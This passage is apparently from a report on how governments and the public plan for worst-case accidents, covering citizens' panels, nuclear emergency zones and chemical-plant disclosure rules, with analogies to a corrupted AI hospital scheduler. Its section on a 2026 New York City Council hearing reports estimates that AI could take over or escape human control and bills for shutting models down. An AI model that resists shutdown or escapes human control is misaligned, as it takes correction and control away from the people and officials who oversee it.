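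Governments can also ignore a panel's recommendations. France's climate convention, 150 people chosen by lot, made 149 proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and the government later weakened others. Cambridge's board had more success, perhaps because the moratorium was about to run out and the council had to decide something. Elected officials can apply pressure in ways a panel can't. Suffolk County, New York, for example, refused to plan an evacuation around a nuclear plant. A panel drawn by lot can only issue a report, so a health authority that wants people to give up their weekends should tell them beforehand which decisions they can change.

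### What have panels on AI discussed?

Several panels have considered AI since 2023. In November that year, the People's Panel on AI brought 11 randomly chosen people to events around the British government's AI Safety Summit and asked for their views on how to govern AI. Meta, working with Stanford University, consulted more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about how AI chatbots should behave. In early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen residents what they wanted from AI in Europe.

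All three were mainly about principles and priorities. None asked its members what should happen next if a particular safety-critical system became corrupted. Officials rehearse such emergencies in tabletop exercises, but usually without the public. Cambridge held a town hall meeting on AI in 2025, but that was even less like what its review board did.

A panel that agrees on "human oversight" has settled very little for the hospitals. Its members might still disagree sharply about whether a night manager should be allowed to switch off the scheduler on a suspicion. Planners need to hear about that disagreement before a manager faces the decision on a Friday night.

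### The New York hearing

The New York City Council asked about a catastrophe at a hearing on 5 October 2026. All 51 members sat as a single committee for the first time since 2022, with ten AI bills before them, according to Stan's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026). The bills include proposals for outside checks on AI models and for a way for humans to shut them down. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. Speaker Julie Menin said three of the companies agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026).

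Menin asked each company to estimate the chance of the worst case. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Former employees of the AI companies were more willing to give odds. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.

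Dwyer had a point that a precise figure would have been guesswork, but her answer gave the council nothing to plan with. The council might have learned more by asking about consequences, such as which city services would stop if a company had to withdraw its model overnight, and how much warning the city would get. Cambridge's councillors had made a similar mistake in 1976, when they asked scientists whether there was zero risk and got an answer about probabilities that satisfied nobody.

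A hearing is a poor place to work through such a question. Elected members question witnesses, who have positions to defend, and the audience listens. New York's hearing lasted nearly ten hours, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. The Cambridge board spent ten times as long on testimony and deliberation. In deliberation, the same people hear all the evidence, argue about it with one another and have to agree on advice. New York's residents had no such role. Before the hearing, Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin's stated aim was to help council members write laws.

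A hearing can, however, compel people to attend. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stayed away on 5 October despite a subpoena and testified at a follow-up hearing only under the threat of further legal action. Menin called its testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. A citizens' jury cannot compel attendance, so it would probably have had to proceed without the company. Cambridge held hearings to make the dispute public and then gave a small group months to study it. The same order would also suit New York, which has subpoena powers and ten bills to consider.

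## How did nuclear power choose which accidents to plan for?

The New York council asked for the odds of a catastrophe and got none. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, also had no credible odds, though it knew roughly how many people a reactor accident might kill. American officials spent the next two decades trying to estimate the odds. They settled which accidents a plant's neighbours should prepare for only after an accident had happened.

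### A worst case without odds

Congress was writing a law on who would pay for a reactor accident and wanted an estimate of the damage. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory produced the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740. Its summary gives the assumed reactor a heat output of 500 megawatts. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, the reactor was 30 miles upwind of a major city and small by later standards. In the worst case, the reactor loses its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment (the heavy structure meant to keep radioactive material in) fail. The scientists estimated that this would cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

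The AEC tried to put these figures in context by polling experts, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), written by the historian of the NRC, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. The experts put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact number. Readers remembered the estimated deaths, and Time magazine later said the report had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument their critics used.

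In 1964 the congressional committee on atomic energy asked for an update. The new estimates were worse because newer reactors were larger and held more radioactive material. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives them as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The AEC again looked for reassuring odds. One contractor, working from the few years of operating records available, could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors running, that could mean two accidents a year. A second method, which relied partly on judgement, gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion, at least 200,000 times lower than the contractor's upper limit.

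The AEC did not publish the update, and it turned down requests for it from anti-nuclear groups and Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska. In 1973, when a lawyer for the campaigners threatened to sue, the AEC's leaders decided they had to release it. They then had to explain the figure of 45,000 deaths and why they had withheld it for eight years.

Engineers designed reactors to withstand a set of "design basis accidents", which were milder than the worst case in WASH-740. Until 1966, regulators assumed that the containment would hold in all of these accidents. They then realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through it. The AEC responded mainly by demanding more reliable emergency cooling, and it moved research money from molten cores to tests of the cooling. An industry association thought research on extreme accidents unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted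 to occur". The AEC also left the most severe accidents out of its environmental reports on the grounds that they were not credible, although the worst case in WASH-740 was still possible.

### Multiplying the odds by the deaths

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the odds of reactor accidents. Nearly 60 experts worked on his Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400. They broke each accident into steps and estimated the chance of each step.

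Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and either of two pumps can then cool the reactor. Each pump fails once in 100 tries. If their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 tries, and this accident will melt the core once in 10 million years. But if both pumps draw on a single power supply that fails once in 1,000 tries, a meltdown is about 11 times as likely, or roughly once in 900,000 years. This is a common-cause failure, and anyone who misses the shared power supply will badly underestimate the risk even if their arithmetic is correct.

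Analysts can multiply the probability of each accident by its death toll to get an average toll, which they can compare with that of air crashes or dam failures. In May 1973 Rasmussen gave the AEC a rough estimate that an accident quickly killing 1,400 people would happen once in 10 billion years, an average of about one death every seven million years. Such an average may help a government choose between power stations, but it is of little use to an ambulance service, because the service will have either no casualties or far more than it can carry.

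The AEC had political reasons for wanting the study. Its general manager hoped Rasmussen would "bury" WASH-740, according to notes that Wellock quotes. Commissioner James Ramey opposed any estimate of deaths until he heard Rasmussen's rough figures and knew that the odds would be low.

The 1974 draft of the Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times the one in a million that the Atomic Energy Commission had expected. For 100 reactors, that is about one meltdown every 170 years. Most of the danger came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, and little from the large ruptures that engineers had designed against.

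Few readers would have learned this from the summary published with the final study in 1975. According to the NRC's copy of the summary, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. A footnote limited the comparison to deaths soon after an accident. *All About Meltdowns*, by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a group critical of nuclear power, lists the study's own worst case as 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 later fatal cancers, so the comparison left out most of the deaths in that case.

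After a congressman complained, the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The panel praised the method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because nobody could put numbers on common-cause failures. Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe, not a summary of the study. On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and declared the study's figure for the overall risk unreliable. It told its staff to keep using the method, mainly to compare one design or accident with another. A few days later, the presenter of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report introduced its broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* by saying the government had been "peddling" unfounded reassurance.

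### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, in the body of their study.

People living nearby got confusing information. The company played down the accident in its first statements, and that afternoon the state's lieutenant governor told reporters the accident was more serious than the company had led him to believe. On the third day, federal officials misunderstood a radiation reading taken above the plant and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh first asked everyone within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and young children within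 five miles to leave.

His advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left, which was reasonable given what they had heard. The surrounding counties had evacuation plans for a five-mile radius. Over the weekend, some officials wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and local planners had to improvise plans for 10 miles and then for 20, an area with more than 600,000 people and several hospitals. In the end the plant released little radiation, and nobody had to use those plans.

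President Jimmy Carter then moved federal responsibility for planning outside the plants to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group often critical of the NRC, FEMA and the NRC assigned on-site planning to plant owners and off-site planning to state and local governments in 1980. The NRC also made these plans a condition of a reactor's licence, which gave local officials a new power.

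### Why 10 miles and 50 miles?

The distances in the new rules came from the planning report that a joint task force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the EPA had finished three months before the accident. State radiation officials had asked for the report because, according to the NRC's policy statement on it, they wanted to know the most severe accident they should plan for.

The task force considered the whole range of accidents and their consequences, giving less weight to the least likely, rather than choosing a single accident to plan for. A plan built around one accident's release size, wind and hours of warning might fail in a different accident. The task force also considered basing its planning zones on risk alone or on what planning would cost, but decided against both. It ended up with two zones, each for a different danger.

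| | Inner zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | About 10 miles | About 50 miles |
| Danger | Radiation from a passing cloud, or from breathing it in | Contaminated milk, crops and water |
| What people do | Stay indoors or leave, possibly within hours | Keep cattle off pasture, test food and withhold it from sale |

The task force started from the EPA's guide levels, the predicted doses at which officials should act to protect people. For the whole body, they were between 1 and 5 rem, well below a dose that causes immediate illness. A radius of 10 miles satisfied three conditions:

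1. In the accidents that a plant had to withstand by design, nobody outside the zone would receive a dose above the guide levels.
2. The same was true of most core meltdowns.
3. In the worst meltdowns, people outside the zone might exceed the guide levels, but they would generally not receive a dose that threatened their lives at once.

Under the third condition, some people more than 10 miles away would still need help in the worst meltdowns. The task force expected officials to extend the response outward from the well-prepared area within 10 miles. For food, it chose 50 miles because shifting winds would spread the cloud and much of the material would have fallen to the ground before reaching that distance. The chance of food exceeding its guide level at 50 miles was roughly the same as the chance of the cloud exceeding its guide level at 10 miles.

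The task force calculated doses at different distances using releases from WASH-1400, whose overall risk figure the NRC disowned the following month. This reliance on WASH-1400 is awkward but does not invalidate the zones, because the task force mainly needed to know how doses fall with distance once a core has melted, and that does not depend on how often cores melt. In their foreword, the NRC and EPA also told governments that the zones should not require a large increase in resources, which must have made 10 miles easier to accept than a figure like 30.

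The NRC's rules then turned the zones into duties:

- The plant must be able to alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and sirens or other means must be able to start warning people in the inner zone within about 15 minutes of the authorities' decision to do so.
- Every year, people in the inner zone must receive basic information on how they would hear of an accident, what they should do and what radiation does. Signs or similar notices must reach visitors.
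- State and local governments must rehearse their part with the plant every two years, and FEMA evaluates how they do. States must rehearse the measures for food at least once every eight years.
- The exercises must vary, so that the staff can't learn one script. Some include an attack on the plant, and in some no significant radiation escapes.

Most of this is risk communication, and residents usually have no say in which accident the exercise simulates. Still, a resident who has read the leaflet can ask why her road is not on the map, and reporters can read FEMA's findings on the exercise.

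### Shoreham

Local officials used their new power on Long Island, where the Long Island Lighting Company was building a reactor at Shoreham. Long Island is narrow, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to reach the rest of New York. Suffolk County began work on an evacuation plan, and its consultants asked residents what they would do in an accident. Far more expected to leave than any official plan would have told to leave, which was believable after Three Mile Island. If everybody drove at once, the families closest to the plant could be stuck behind people who had no need to leave.

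In February 1983 the county legislature concluded that no plan could protect the public and refused to adopt one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the decision. The company then wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic, but the courts held that a private company had no legal authority to do police work. When the company rehearsed the plan in 1986, the county and the state did not take part. FEMA's regional director resigned after his superiors told him to remove a statement that the public's safety could not be assured without the local authorities' participation.

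The NRC changed its rules in 1987 so that a local government could no longer block a licence by refusing to take part in emergency planning. It reasoned that in a real emergency, officials would do their best and would probably follow the company's plan. That is a reasonable assumption, but officials who have never rehearsed a plan may carry it out badly. The NRC granted Shoreham a full licence in April 1989, after the company had already agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar. The plant ran some low-power tests but never operated commercially. Customers paid most of its roughly $6 billion cost through their electricity bills.

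Shoreham is the clearest case of a public planning basis changing a decision. Suffolk County could argue about roads, bridges and the behaviour of bus drivers, which its officials knew better than the NRC did, without having to estimate the odds of a meltdown. It is harder to say whether the county was right. Many residents didn't want the plant, and an evacuation plan was the one part of the licence they could withhold. A company could lose a safe plant in the same way. Approving or rejecting the plant would have cost far less if the requirement had come before construction began.

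### Fukushima and the safety myth

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The authorities had planned for smaller accidents. Their emergency planning covered a radius of 8 to 10 kilometres, but within about a day the government had ordered people to leave an area with twice that radius.

A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the authorities could have foreseen it. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, and its regulators had long told the public that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. The Japanese call this belief the safety myth. It made preparation hard to defend, since any new precaution could look like an admission that existing plants were unsafe. The commission gave two examples:

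- In the early 1990s a government safety body considered whether plants should be ready for a long loss of all power. It decided that they need not be, and it asked the operators to help write the justification.
- In 2006 another regulator resisted new planning zones based on international standards, partly because it feared that they would make residents anxious.

Annual drills had not prepared anyone for an accident on this scale either. The commission found that when the government first ordered people within three kilometres to leave, on the evening of 11 March, only about a fifth of residents in the towns beside the plant knew of the accident. Many left with almost nothing, expecting to be home within days. At least 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes in the 20-kilometre zone had died by the end of March.

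Japan also had a computer system, SPEEDI, that predicted where radioactive material would drift, but the government did not publish its results until 23 March. By then, some people from the town of Namie had fled north-west, into the path of the heaviest contamination. The parliamentary commission doubted that SPEEDI could have guided the first evacuations, because the engineers had no reliable figures for what was escaping. A separate government inquiry thought that even rough forecasts would have helped towns decide which way to evacuate. The second view seems stronger for the people of Namie, who needed to know only which way the wind was likely to carry the material.

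On 25 March, Shunsuke Kondo, the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, gave the prime minister's office a document of about 15 pages describing a worst case. If another explosion drove the workers away and the pools of used fuel lost their cooling, people as far as 170 kilometres from the plant might have to move. People as far as 250 kilometres away, including those in Tokyo, might be allowed to leave. Only a small group of officials saw the document, and the public did not learn its details until the following winter. Goshi Hosono, a minister, later said that the government had feared causing needless worry and that there would have been time to evacuate people even in the worst case.

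His second point has some merit. Kondo was describing events that would have unfolded over weeks, and publishing the document during the crisis could have sent millions of people onto the roads that evacuees needed. But the government had to decide whether to publish it in an emergency because nobody had discussed such an accident openly beforehand. The US NRC advised Americans in Japan to stay at least 50 miles from Fukushima, five times the radius within which it required evacuation plans at home. Campaigners asked for larger planning zones in the United States, but the NRC refused in 2014, saying officials could extend a response beyond 10 miles if necessary.

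### The American rules in 2026

The 10-mile and 50-mile zones still apply to large American reactors, and the rule on emergency plans still refers to the task force's 1978 report, as CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the rule shows. Since the end of 2023, owners of small reactors can instead calculate the area in which someone might receive more than 1 rem over four days and in which people would need to act promptly. If that area lies inside the plant's fence, the NRC requires no special emergency plan for people living nearby.

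The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants to extend this approach. The package announced in its *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades* (2026) would let every type of reactor have a zone suited to its design. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency would also relax some requirements for exercises and public warning systems, but would still have to find "reasonable assurance" that protective measures can and will be taken. The NRC's chairman hoped to finish the rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It was still a proposal when the agency completed a separate rule on reactor test data, its first major reactor rule under the president's 2025 order to reform the agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

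There is a good case for the change, because a reactor with a hundredth of the fuel can't contaminate as large an area, and evacuations can kill people, as they did around Fukushima. PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* describes a separate NRC plan to consider requiring protective measures to be likely to do more good than harm. Critics object that the NRC is trusting new designs before anyone has run them for long. In Common Dreams' *Expert Warns US Nuclear Agency's 'Reckless' New Rule Will Weaken Emergency Safety*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called an earlier decision to license new reactors without plans for the surrounding area "reckless" and pointed out that FEMA also had concerns.

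The dispute is partly about Rasmussen's method. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that another set of rules for advanced reactors, which the NRC approved in March, makes estimates of probability central to emergency planning. Analysts have had 50 years to improve those estimates, and they can check them against a long operating record for existing reactors, but not for a new design. If a new reactor's owner misses a common-cause failure, the calculated zone may be too small, and the neighbours will have no plan to extend. Fewer outsiders will examine those plans, too. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a rule published in November omits emergency preparedness outside the plant from the subjects that the NRC's independent committee of reactor safety experts reviews.

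### What does not carry over to AI

Nuclear planners can draw a circle on a map because a plant stays in one place and radiation weakens with distance. They also know the hazard, since a given dose does the same harm whichever pump failed, and instruments can measure it. Planners for the hospital scheduler from the Friday night update would need a list of the services that rely on the model, rather than a radius like the NRC's. The model may run in a data centre in another country, and a patient one street from an affected hospital may be in no danger if her own hospital uses a different model. A corrupted schedule also sets off no alarm, so planners can't count on even the short warning that a reactor gives. And a meltdown at one plant does not cause meltdowns at others, whereas one bad update spreads the same night to every hospital that uses the model.

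The task force's reasoning applies to other fields more readily than its planning distances do. It planned for what a release would do to people and how they would have to respond, without settling which failure would cause the release. Hospital planners could treat delayed care the same way, since a patient whose urgent scan is ten days late needs the same help whether an attacker or a careless supplier caused the delay.

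## What happened when chemical plants had to publish their worst cases?

The nuclear task force planned for a range of accidents. The EPA instead required every chemical plant to calculate a single worst case using the same method, and Congress originally intended the public to see the results. The rules were a response to a disaster in India.

### Bhopal and the right to know

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, and about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, drifted over the surrounding neighbourhoods. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Official death counts start at more than 2,000, and some estimates exceed 15,000. Most people living nearby didn't know what the plant stored. Many ran and so breathed in more of the gas, and doctors treated victims without knowing what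 they had inhaled.

Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a leak of a different chemical there sent about 135 people to hospital, and in October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The act required plants to report the hazardous chemicals they stored. Many manufacturers also had to report what they released each year, for inclusion in a public register called the Toxics Release Inventory.

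The act also created local emergency planning committees made up of officials, firefighters, hospital staff, journalists, residents and plant managers. Each committee writes an emergency plan, reviews it every year and answers residents' questions about local chemicals. This is a sensible way to collect local knowledge, but Congress provided no regular money for it. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that counted 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or whose status was unknown. Residents in roughly a third of the districts may therefore have no working committee to answer their questions.

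Residents could now learn which chemicals a plant stored, but not how far a leak might spread. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require plants with large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals to submit a risk management plan that included their worst case. The EPA issued the detailed rules in 1996.

### How to calculate a worst case

EPA guidance defines the worst case as the failure of a single vessel or pipe that sends a dangerous concentration the farthest. For a toxic gas, the calculation goes like this:

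1. Take the largest amount that any one vessel holds.
2. Assume that all of it escapes in 10 minutes.
3. Assume a light wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, so that the cloud hardly thins out as it drifts.
4. Give credit only for passive safeguards, such as a building or an earth bank, which work without power or anyone's help. They must also be able to survive the accident, as Hall and Johnson (2020), in *Offsite Consequence Analysis Requirements & Modeling*, told California inspectors. Shut-off valves, water sprays and alert operators count for nothing.
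5. Look up how far the gas travels before serious injuries from a short exposure become unlikely.
6. Draw a circle with that radius around the plant and estimate how many people live inside it.

Suppose a water treatment plant keeps a 90-ton rail car of chlorine in the open. If all 180,000 pounds escaped over 10 minutes, the release rate would be 18,000 pounds a minute. The EPA's tables estimate that the chlorine would travel about 14 miles in a built-up area, or 25 miles in open country, before falling to three parts per million, which most people could breathe for an hour without lasting harm. If the car stood in a closed building that would survive the leak, the plant could reduce the rate in its calculation to 55%, or 9,900 pounds a minute.

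A circle with a 14-mile radius covers more than 600 square miles, but the cloud would drift in one direction and reach only a small part of it. Real leaks have also done less damage than the circle suggests. When a train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, tore open a rail car carrying chlorine in January 2005, about 60 tons escaped. Nine people died, and the authorities evacuated about 5,400 people from within a mile. The EPA therefore also asks plants for a milder, more likely scenario, in which they can take into account the effect of valves and sprays.

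The main advantage of this method was that a chemical plant could state its worst case without estimating how often it would happen. The AEC, by contrast, had spent years looking for reassuring probabilities to put beside WASH-740. Residents could also compare two plants, because both had used the same assumptions.

The rules for calculating the worst case have gaps, however. They count only one vessel, so a fire that bursts two neighbouring rail cars is worse than the official worst case. They also cover only the chemicals on the EPA's list. A fertiliser company in West, Texas, submitted a plan for an ammonia gas leak, but in April 2013 its store of ammonium nitrate, which was not on the list, exploded and killed 15 people.

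A health authority could write a similar rule for the hospital scheduler. Each hospital would assume that the model handling the most patients is corrupted and that nobody notices for two weeks, and would count only safeguards that work without anyone becoming suspicious. A separate program that never lets an urgent patient wait longer than a fixed number of days would count, but a manager with the power to switch off the scheduler would not. The two-week period is arbitrary, like the 10 minutes in the chemical rule, but it would at least have every hospital describe the same failure.

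### The fight over the internet in 1999

Plants had to submit their first plans by 21 June 1999, and the EPA intended to put them online, including the worst-case scenarios. The FBI and other security agencies objected that terrorists could search such a database for the plants where an attack would kill the most people. The EPA agreed not to post the scenarios, but campaigners could still request the whole database under the Freedom of Information Act and post it themselves.

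Congress restricted public access to the worst-case scenarios through the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which the president signed on 5 August 1999. An EPA factsheet explains that access would be limited for a year while the government studied the question. The act still required plants to hold a public meeting by 5 February 2000, according to FindLaw's *Don’t Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans*. Neighbours could hear a summary of the worst case from the plant's manager, although the government could not publish it on a website.

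In a 2000 study, the Department of Justice found that gathering scattered public facts in one place would help criminals choose a target. An EPA study that year found that disclosure would probably make accidents fewer and less severe. The findings don't contradict each other, and the agencies' joint rule that August tried to take both into account by putting paper copies in federal reading rooms.

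The reading rooms are still in use. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* sets out the conditions:

- Visitors may take notes on a scenario but may not copy it.
- With photo identification, they may see the scenarios of up to 10 plants a month, anywhere in the country.
- They may also see those of every plant that could affect the area of their own local committee, if they can prove that they live or work there.
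- Many rooms need several days' notice to have the pages printed, and some states have no room at all.

The monthly limit makes it hard for an attacker to rank the country's plants by how many people they endanger, and also for a journalist or researcher who might want to know which plants most need to change.

After the attacks of September 2001, the EPA also took the rest of the plans offline, including accident histories and prevention measures that Congress had left public. The government was slower to secure the plants themselves. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that federal security laws covered some drinking water plants and ports but left many other chemical sites unregulated, including wastewater plants. For several years, then, people living near a wastewater plant had lost easy access to its plan, while federal security rules still did not cover the plant.

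### Did disclosure make anyone safer?

Nobody has properly tested the effect of publishing worst cases, because the scenarios have been available only in reading rooms for almost as long as they have existed. The best evidence comes from other kinds of disclosure.

Reported releases of the chemicals first listed in the Toxics Release Inventory fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that investors had reacted as soon as the first figures came out in June 1989. The companies in his sample lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value in a day. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. These findings support the incentive argument, although investors were reacting to actual pollution and not to an accident that might never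 happen.

Some of the reported improvement was not real. A plant has to report a chemical only if its use exceeds a threshold, so a plant that drops just below it can stop reporting while still releasing nearly as much as before. Lori Bennear calculated in 2008 that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the measurements.

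A study of drinking water comes closer to showing cause and effect. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to write an annual water quality report, but only the larger ones had to mail it to every customer. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail the report cut their violations of water standards by 30% to 44%, allowing for other differences, and their more serious violations by 40% to 57%. Suppliers collect their own samples, so changes in testing may have contributed.

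Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) studied American mines. Since 2010, publicly traded companies have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, though the regulator already published those records on its website. Safety citations at these companies' mines then fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with other mines. Because the records were already public, this suggests that the effect of disclosure depends heavily on whether the information reaches people who can act on it, and by that standard a reading room is one of the weakest forms of disclosure.

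Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) reports EPA figures showing that reportable chemical accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The EPA uses this fall to argue that the older rules were working. The fall can't be evidence for publishing the scenarios, because they were in reading rooms throughout that period. The count also depends on plants reporting their own accidents.

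Some plants did remove the danger. The Blue Plains wastewater plant in Washington, D.C., had kept rail cars of chlorine a few miles from the Capitol, but switched to a form of bleach within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. A survey by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, found 284 sites that had switched to safer chemicals or processes, or moved to safer locations, by 2006. In most cases, it is not known whether managers acted out of concern for the public, fear of an attack or a wish to avoid the cost of the paperwork.

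A shrinking worst case can also mislead, as the register did. A plant that replaces its rail car with one-ton cylinders reduces its worst-case circle in a built-up area from about 14 miles to 1.3, because the calculation counts only the largest vessel. But the plant needs 90 cylinders to hold the same amount of chlorine, and workers have to move and connect each one. A hospital group could do the same with AI by splitting its scheduler into ten systems that all run on one supplier's model. Each system's reported worst case would be modest, but one corrupted update would still affect all ten.

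### The European approach

Europe's rules are named after Seveso, an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud containing dioxin in July 1976. The current version, the Seveso III directive of 2012, has applied to roughly 12,000 sites since June 2015. It doesn't prescribe a single worst case, and countries use different methods. The Netherlands has relied heavily on calculated probabilities of death, while Germany has generally preferred to plan around selected accident scenarios.

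The directive requires more disclosure to the public. Every site's neighbours must be able to find out online, in simple terms, what the site does, which dangerous substances it holds, how they would hear of an accident and what they should do. For the most hazardous sites, the information must also include a summary of the main types of accident and the measures to deal with them. The operators of those sites must send safety instructions at least every five years to everyone an accident could affect, without being asked.

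The authorities must also write an external emergency plan for the area around each of the most hazardous sites. They must give the people concerned an early chance to comment, and they must test the plan and, if necessary, revise it at least every three years. A government can exempt a site that could not cause a major accident beyond its fence, and can withhold details for reasons such as public security.

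The duties to inform people and to test the plans depend on each other. A resident who has received the instructions can notice during a test that she never heard the siren, and officials running a test have to find out whether anyone read the instructions. But neither duty guarantees a good response. When the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen, France, caught fire early on 26 September 2019, officials waited about five hours to sound the sirens. Residents had to guess what was in the soot until 1 October, when the government published a list of the more than 5,000 tonnes of products that had burned.

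### American access in 2026

American rules on what a plant must tell its neighbours have changed with each recent administration, as EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) shows.

| Year | What the rule offered the public | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Anyone could ask a plant about its chemical hazards, and the plant had 45 days to answer | The EPA withdrew it in 2019, before plants had to comply |
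| 2019 | A public meeting after a serious accident | Still in force |
| 2024 | People living, working or spending a lot of time within six miles could ask | Plants need not comply until 10 May 2027 |
| 2026 (proposed) | No right to ask the plant, but an EPA website with basic facts | Final rule pending |

The EPA chose six miles in 2024 because 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals fall within it. The chlorine car's worst-case distance is longer, so a family 10 miles away could be within it and still have no right to an answer. The date in the table comes from Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). If the EPA finishes its new rule before that date, the public's right to question a plant will have been adopted twice without ever taking effect.

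The EPA opened the website on 1 March 2024, with a map of the plants but without their worst cases. It took the site down on 18 April 2025, according to Rogers (2025), and said it was reconsidering the tool. Jacobin's *Trump’s EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025) reports that chemical industry lobbyists had asked for this. The EPA now proposes to bring the site back without the map and let people search only by county or plant name. The site would list each plant's chemicals, past accidents and scheduled exercises.

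In a comment on the proposal, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, argued that too much transparency can help terrorists and hostile states choose targets. The EPA said in the proposal that it knew of no new data linking the release of such information to more crime. It also cited a database that lists no terrorist attack on a North American process plant since the 1970s. That record is reassuring about the basic facts on the website, but it is weaker evidence about the worst cases, since few people have been able to read them. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (EDGI, 2026), a research group that tracks changes to government websites, argued that removing the site had undermined the consultation because people had to comment on changes to a tool they could no longer open.

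In July 2026 the EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* still listed the site as offline and directed people to the reading rooms, freedom of information requests and a service for checking whether a chemical accident could affect a given address. Campaigners have meanwhile built their own map, which is open to everyone, including the people the agency wanted to keep from seeing the EPA's own. Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource* describes how the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters now shows the plants alongside nearby schools and hospitals and updates the map about once a week.

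## How has computing discussed its own dangerous failures?

American law required chemical plants to calculate a worst case, but no general law required software companies to do the same. For decades the public learned about dangerous computer failures mainly from congressional inquiries, engineers who spoke up and volunteers who collected reports. The main exception was the year 2000 problem, a software fault that governments prepared for openly.

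### False warnings of a missile attack

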